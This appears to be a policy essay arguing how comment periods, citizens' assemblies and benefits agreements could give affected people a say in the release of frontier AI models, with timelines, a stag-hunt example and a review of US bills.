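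The case against assemblies is that a government should have to keep justifying itself to the people it harms. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that a decision is legitimate only if citizens actively demand reasons from the authorities, and that assemblies can sideline or even undermine this process because they are so useful to the authorities. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont similarly objects to letting assemblies make binding decisions, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people whose discussions they took no part in. The neighbours of the incinerator need allies among the million people who live further away. If those people conclude that citizens like themselves have already looked into the matter, they may stop listening to the neighbours, even if the assembly had no members from the affected streets.

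This objection is especially strong against the evidence above, because the surveys measured the opinions of the general public. Even the "losers" in Luxembourg and Ireland were only people who disagreed with a policy, and many may have had little at stake. An assembly could raise average acceptance in these surveys while the people who bear most of the harm stay just as opposed and become more isolated.

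Using participation to win acceptance for a decision is easiest to defend when the authority could still have chosen differently and the affected people had a real chance to change the result, because their acceptance is then based on something true. It is much harder to defend when acceptance depends on a false impression. That would be the case if Berliners had been reassured by their government's claim to have taken up nearly all of its climate assembly's recommendations, since hardly any of the recommendations had changed a decision.

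## What each mechanism would need to work for model release

People who live beside a planned power line know where it will run and often have years to argue about it. A frontier model isn't tied to one place, and its developer cannot list in advance everyone it will harm. The same model may teach a student in Lagos and help a thief in Leeds write a fraudulent email. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost any use.

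Developers also release models much faster than dams get built. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whereas a full environmental statement at the US Forest Service took a median of 2.8 years. Developers keep some important facts secret, often for good security reasons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

Participation is easier for model release than for a dam in one way, because a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model until it publishes the weights. Affected people can therefore influence the release even after the first customers have started using the model, which is rarely possible once a dam is in use.

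The table gives a version of each mechanism that allows for these differences, and for what has made participation effective elsewhere.

| | Comment period | Citizens' assembly | Benefits agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, including groups the developer must contact | A random sample of the public, with affected people as witnesses | An organisation that can withhold money, labour or permission |
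| What they see | A draft risk assessment without the dangerous details | Past releases, test results and experts who disagree | The contract and regular public reports |
| When | Between the first tests and general release | Every year or two, before developers train the models concerned | While the developer still needs the organisation's consent |
| What the developer owes them | A written answer to each issue | Compliance with their rules, or published reasons for refusing | Specific duties with deadlines |
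| What happens if it ignores them | The release has to wait | A regulator or the company's trustees can block the release | Fixed payments, and a right to sue |

### Commenting on a draft risk assessment

Developers often publish long reports on a model's risks. If a report appears at launch, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5, comments on it come too late to affect the launch, so the public would need to see a draft beforehand.

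A useful draft would compare several release options. When US agencies credited public comments with changing a project, the change was most often to one of the alternatives, so a draft that describes only the developer's preferred plan gives commenters less to comment on. If a model is good at hacking, the developer might release it to everyone with safeguards, limit it to defenders for another two months, or keep it inside the company. The draft would explain who would gain from each option, whom it might harm and how sure the developer is.

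Suppose a developer reports in a draft that its new model can find flaws in medical equipment, and proposes a general release in eight weeks. A hospital engineer in Brazil replies that only a visiting technician can update the drug pumps on her wards, and that he comes twice a year. The developer could postpone the release, block requests about such pumps, pay for extra visits, or go ahead and explain why. The engineer has told the developer something it probably didn't know, and she needed no knowledge of machine learning to do so.

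But she would have to hear about the draft. An open invitation on a company's website will mostly reach people who already follow AI. The developer should also contact organisations whose members are likely to bear the harm, such as hospital associations and groups of volunteer software maintainers, and accept comments in their languages.

### Fitting 45 days into a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a delay that could leave time for comments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on later models.

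This wait applies to using a much stronger model to build the next one. It would not stop a company from selling the model to the public on the first day. But if the company also delayed general release for the same period, it could allow 45 days for public comments, as US agencies typically do.

| Stage | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests and draft assessment | Days 1–7 | Days 1–21 |
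| Public comments | Days 8–52 | Days 22–66 |
| Answers, changes and final decision | Days 53–60 | Days 67–90 |

The 60-day version is probably too short. It leaves 15 days for everything except the comments, while Anthropic spent six weeks using and testing Mythos Preview before announcing it. The last stage is only eight days, which is very little time to act on a good comment. When the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic needed up to 19 days to train a new safeguard and restore access. That would fit into the last stage of the 90-day version but not the 60-day one.

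A developer could save time by describing the expected uses, the harms it will look for and the available safeguards while it is still training the model, much as a US agency announces a project and asks what it should study. The public would then have only the test results left to review, and three weeks might be enough for that. A 60-day wait could include 21 days of testing, 21 days of comments and 18 days for the developer to respond.

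Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and has said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Fourteen days is too short for any of these mechanisms, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate even for its intended purpose.

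Developers are likely to object that 45 days is too long. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay to the model "very substantial", and 45 days is three days longer. If the comment period began only when a model was otherwise ready, it would delay the launch. But it could overlap with safety work. Anthropic spent the nine weeks between its two releases in 2026 building safeguards, so it could have taken comments for 45 of those days without delaying the second release.

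Customers can also keep using the previous model in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026) make a similar point about research in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They applied Amodei's wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that waiting 60 days for each new AI model would delay superintelligence by only about four months in total, while waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock mean this as a criticism, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, but the result is more reassuring for anyone worried that a comment period would slow AI development too much.

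The previous model is a poor substitute if only the new one can do something urgent, such as finding flaws that attackers are about to exploit. In that case, the developer could give defenders access while the public comments on the general release.

Competition is a harder problem than delay. A developer that holds a comment period when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, and will be tempted to shorten the period when a rival announces a launch. A legal duty would remove this temptation among the companies it covers, but developers abroad could still release first.

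### Secret facts and AI-written comments

Security is another reason to keep the public out, but most commenters don't need the sensitive details. The engineer needs to know that the model can find flaws in medical equipment, but not where those flaws are. She also needs to know which safeguards the developer plans and when it wants to launch. The developer could remove the sensitive details from the public draft and show the full text to a few outside reviewers, who would say whether the cuts hid anything commenters ought to know. Anthropic already asks the reviewers of its risk reports for a similar judgement.

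Publishing a draft would still carry some risk, because rivals would learn what a model can do weeks before they could try it, and thieves would have a reason to steal it. Anthropic nevertheless described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in public while withholding the model, so a developer can publish a good deal at this stage, though it should secure the weights first.

AI systems could also flood a comment period, because they can write thousands of objections that look technical and differ slightly from one another. Checking 10,000 of these at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, so the developer would need around 25 people working full time for the last 24 days of the 90-day timetable. Copies of the same letter would be a small problem, since the developer would answer each issue only once.

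The company could use AI to sort the comments, but then it would be using its own model to help decide which objections to its products deserve an answer. A regulator or another independent body should do the sorting. That body could publish a list of the issues and show which comments it placed under each, so people could complain if it had missed their point. The deadline should stay fixed, because otherwise a competitor could delay a launch by generating more comments.

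Identity checks would reduce the flood of comments, but might also deter employees who fear retaliation from commenting. Banning comments written with AI would be worse, because nobody could enforce the ban reliably and it would mainly harm people who need help to read a long report in a foreign language and respond within 45 days. AI may make commenting practical for them for the first time.

### Making the developer answer

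In US environmental reviews, the duty to respond mattered more when opponents could sue over a poor answer. A comment period on models would need a similar way to enforce that duty. The simplest rule would forbid general release until the developer had answered every issue on the independent list and a regulator had checked that the answers were complete. The regulator would not have to agree with the answers.

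Without a regulator, a company could give this power to its board or to a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company could take it back by changing its own policy.

Ordinary liability law might also put some pressure on developers to answer comments. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If hackers later attacked the drug pumps, the engineer's unanswered letter would make it harder for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. This gives a commenter some leverage without a special right to sue. But it also gives developers a reason not to invite warnings, so few may hold a comment period unless the law requires one.

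Open-weight models need stricter timing, because the developer has to respond to comments before it publishes the weights. It could first offer the model through its own website for 90 days, collect comments and evidence of misuse, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Users who want to run the model on their own machines would have to wait, but they would get it if the trial went well.

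### An assembly that sets standing rules

A citizens' assembly is too slow to judge a single release. The meetings alone usually take several weeks, and organisers need time to recruit members and prepare evidence. In Snohomish County, a year passed between the council's vote for an assembly and the final report. An assembly could instead set rules for how much risk is acceptable, and developers would apply them to every model until another assembly revised them.

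It should concentrate on questions that expertise alone cannot settle, such as how long hospitals should have to prepare before everyone gets a model that is good at hacking, or whether large companies should get access before everyone else. Members could also consider whether a developer should launch a model after testers have made progress towards breaking its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Fable 5. "Is this model safe?" would be a poor question for members, because they cannot test the model themselves and their answer would soon be out of date.

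An assembly's rules must be precise enough for someone else to apply. "Release models responsibly" is too vague, but an assembly could recommend that a model able to find serious flaws in common software be available only to defenders for at least 60 days, and longer if the maintainers of the most important software have not finished their repairs. Members would need engineers and lawyers to help with the wording, and more time to debate the resulting rules together than the French climate convention had.

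Many people doubt that ordinary citizens can understand model release well enough. Citizens certainly could not tell whether a test for biological weapons risk was sound, and would have to rely on experts for that, as members of Ireland's assembly did on abortion. Citizens should also hear from the people who would have to apply the rules, which the Snohomish County assembly did not do.

A more difficult objection is that facts and values are hard to separate. Anthropic's earlier threshold for biological weapons, for example, was whether a model could "significantly help" attackers. Deciding that takes both laboratory evidence and a view about how much danger is acceptable. Experts could describe several concrete cases, explain where they disagree about how likely each one is, and ask members which they would tolerate. Technical staff could then turn the answers into tests. Because the tests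 might distort what members meant, members should see them before the rules take effect.

An assembly's rule would also do little to constrain a developer that could change it alone just as a model neared the rule's limit, as Anthropic did with that threshold. A small panel of former assembly members could approve urgent changes and settle doubtful cases during the 60 to 90 days. The panel would have to work confidentially, as the company's outside testers do.

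### Proposals for global and local assemblies

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, call for an assembly to help set the pace of AI worldwide. They argue that it should represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Their main concern is how fast companies develop AI, which also affects how soon they have new models to release.

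They compare the race between companies, and the larger race between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this example from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take it. For AI companies, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals.

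An invented example shows why it matters whether they are right. Two companies each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow down too. But if racing alone were worth 5, the company would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and trusting its rival more would not change that.

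Landemore and Tang believe the situation is closer to the first version, so companies and governments mostly need assurance that others are keeping their promises. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let inside could provide some of that assurance. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so rivals, especially rival governments, have little reason to trust the evaluators. The case for a global assembly is that it could be a witness everyone finds credible.

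The evidence that companies would prefer a joint slowdown is weak. Landemore and Tang point out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, but such statements are easy to make. If the leaders mean it, they want a change that none of them can easily make alone, which is the situation where assemblies have helped most.

Independence from any government would be a strength for the assembly, but it would also leave it without a powerful sponsor like the French climate convention's. If organisers drew 100 members at random from the world's population, about four would be American and 17 Chinese, which may make the assembly fairer but would not help it win support in Congress. To have much influence, it would need the main governments and companies to commit publicly, before it met, to follow its recommendations or respond to them.

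Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizens' deliberation to become a central part of international AI governance, and wants local decisions about AI to reflect the views of everyone they affect. It launched a whitepaper in July 2026 around a series of events in Geneva, followed by recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

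This approach could reach people whom a single assembly would miss. People in a fishing village and people in a city hospital may fear different things from the same model, and local meetings could bring out these differences before a global assembly chose its questions. But the campaign's goals concern diplomats and communities rather than companies' launch dates. To affect a release, the results would have to be included in a rule or risk assessment that a developer had to use.

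### A benefits agreement with someone who can refuse

A benefits agreement works only if the developer wants something from the other side. People who may be defrauded by criminals using a model have nothing to offer its developer, so an organisation with more bargaining power would have to negotiate for them. The most obvious candidates are host towns, unions and large public buyers.

A host town can refuse to approve a data centre, but it would struggle to use this power to influence a model release. Under anti-bribery laws, the town can safely accept only benefits connected to the harm the building may cause, and a promise about when the company will launch a model is hardly connected to that harm.

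AI companies' own employees have more direct leverage because they are hard to replace. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees at leading AI companies have called on the US government to support an international slowdown. A union could turn such a statement into a negotiation, for example over a minimum testing period. But signing a letter is much easier than going on strike, and the employees' pay depends on the company's success. Unions in other industries can bargain with employers over how they use AI, but this affects a model's sales more than its release.

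A large public buyer is the most promising party to make an agreement with a developer. Snohomish County is too small to influence a frontier developer, but a national health service or a group of states might be large enough. Suppose a group of public hospitals spends $200 million a year on a developer's models. In return for a long contract, the developer promises to give 60 days' notice before the general release of any model above an agreed level of hacking ability, and to pay $1 million for each day it falls short. If it gives only 40 days' notice, it owes $20 million, a tenth of the yearly contract.

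That is a serious penalty, but a developer that expected to earn more than $20 million from launching early could pay it and launch anyway, so the amount would have to grow with the size of the launch. The hospitals should also be able to collect it automatically, for instance from a letter of credit like the one in Lancaster's draft agreement, because officials can easily let a penalty lapse, as happened in New York State.

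The hospitals' managers may want a powerful model sooner and more cheaply than their patients do. Patients and staff should therefore help choose the terms, and their organisations should have an independent right to enforce them. Those organisations should not depend on the developer's money. Anthropic's grants to open-source organisations, for example, probably helped make software safer, but an organisation that needs the next grant may hesitate to oppose a release. Several signatories in Brooklyn had this conflict of interest.

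### Deciding where people use the models

Suresh and colleagues think people can have more say over particular uses of a model than over the model itself. They compared how much power existing attempts at participation gave the participants. Asking people to rank a model's answers was only consultation. Letting them help write its rules, as Anthropic did with its public constitution, gave them somewhat more power, but still little say over whether the company developed the model or what effect it had.

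Their alternative has three layers. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" built on it consists of shared tools, standards and governance for one field, such as reproductive health. The "surface" is a particular service, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Patients and nurses can judge that chatbot from experience, and clinics can build on the shared subfloor instead of each starting from scratch. Suresh and colleagues illustrate the approach with case studies in clinical care, financial services and journalism.

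This layer could also give people some influence over releases. A body of patients and clinicians could require any model used in hospitals to pass its tests, and hospitals could agree not to buy one that failed. A developer that wanted to sell to those hospitals would have a reason to consult the body before release.

But participation by sector would not control people who ignore the rules. If a bank refuses a model because its customers distrust it, a fraudster can still use that model against them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do, so participation by sector would not have addressed the main danger in that case. It is better suited to preventing harm from approved uses, such as bad medical advice, than to preventing hacking or the development of biological weapons.

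### Expert regulators and the proposals in Congress

Some people would leave release decisions to expert evaluators and public regulators, and there are good reasons to do so. Regulators can see secret information, they answer to courts and elected politicians, and they can act quickly, as the US government did over Fable 5.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals along these lines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

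| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block release |

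Hashim and colleagues mention no formal role for affected people in any of these proposals, though their comparison is short and could have left out a minor consultation clause. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help people after a model had harmed them and might make developers more careful beforehand, but it would not give affected people a say in the release.

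The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also emphasized experts. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer invites feedback on the SAFE AI Act but says the sponsors are seeking input from "experts and safety leaders".

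Experts are the right people to estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk a hospital in Brazil should bear so that programmers elsewhere can have a better tool. Elected politicians have more authority to make such choices, but only for their own voters. An assembly could advise on acceptable risk, and a comment period could supply facts the experts lacked. The regulator would still make the final decision.

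The MONITOR Act would be the easiest of the three to adapt, because it already includes an approval before release. The regulator could publish the developer's draft assessment and withhold approval until the developer had answered the comments. Under the SAFE AI Act, people could take part earlier, while the standards are being drafted. US agencies usually take comments on draft regulations, so the public might get a say in the standards unless the final law exempted the standards from that process. An assembly could also advise on how strict they should be. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the verification organisations could be required to consult affected groups, but those groups would have no binding standard to invoke.

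A regulator could also gain affected people's knowledge by hiring people who have it, much as environmental review led agencies to hire fisheries scientists. If it had to study how releasing a model would affect hospitals, it would have a reason to hire people who had run hospital computer systems.

States may be able to experiment sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. A state could require a comment period for models offered to its residents, although a developer might respond by launching there last.

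Congress is likely to be slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Even if the bill became law in early 2027, those measures would not apply until the second half of 2028. A developer could publish a draft assessment before its next launch without waiting for a law.
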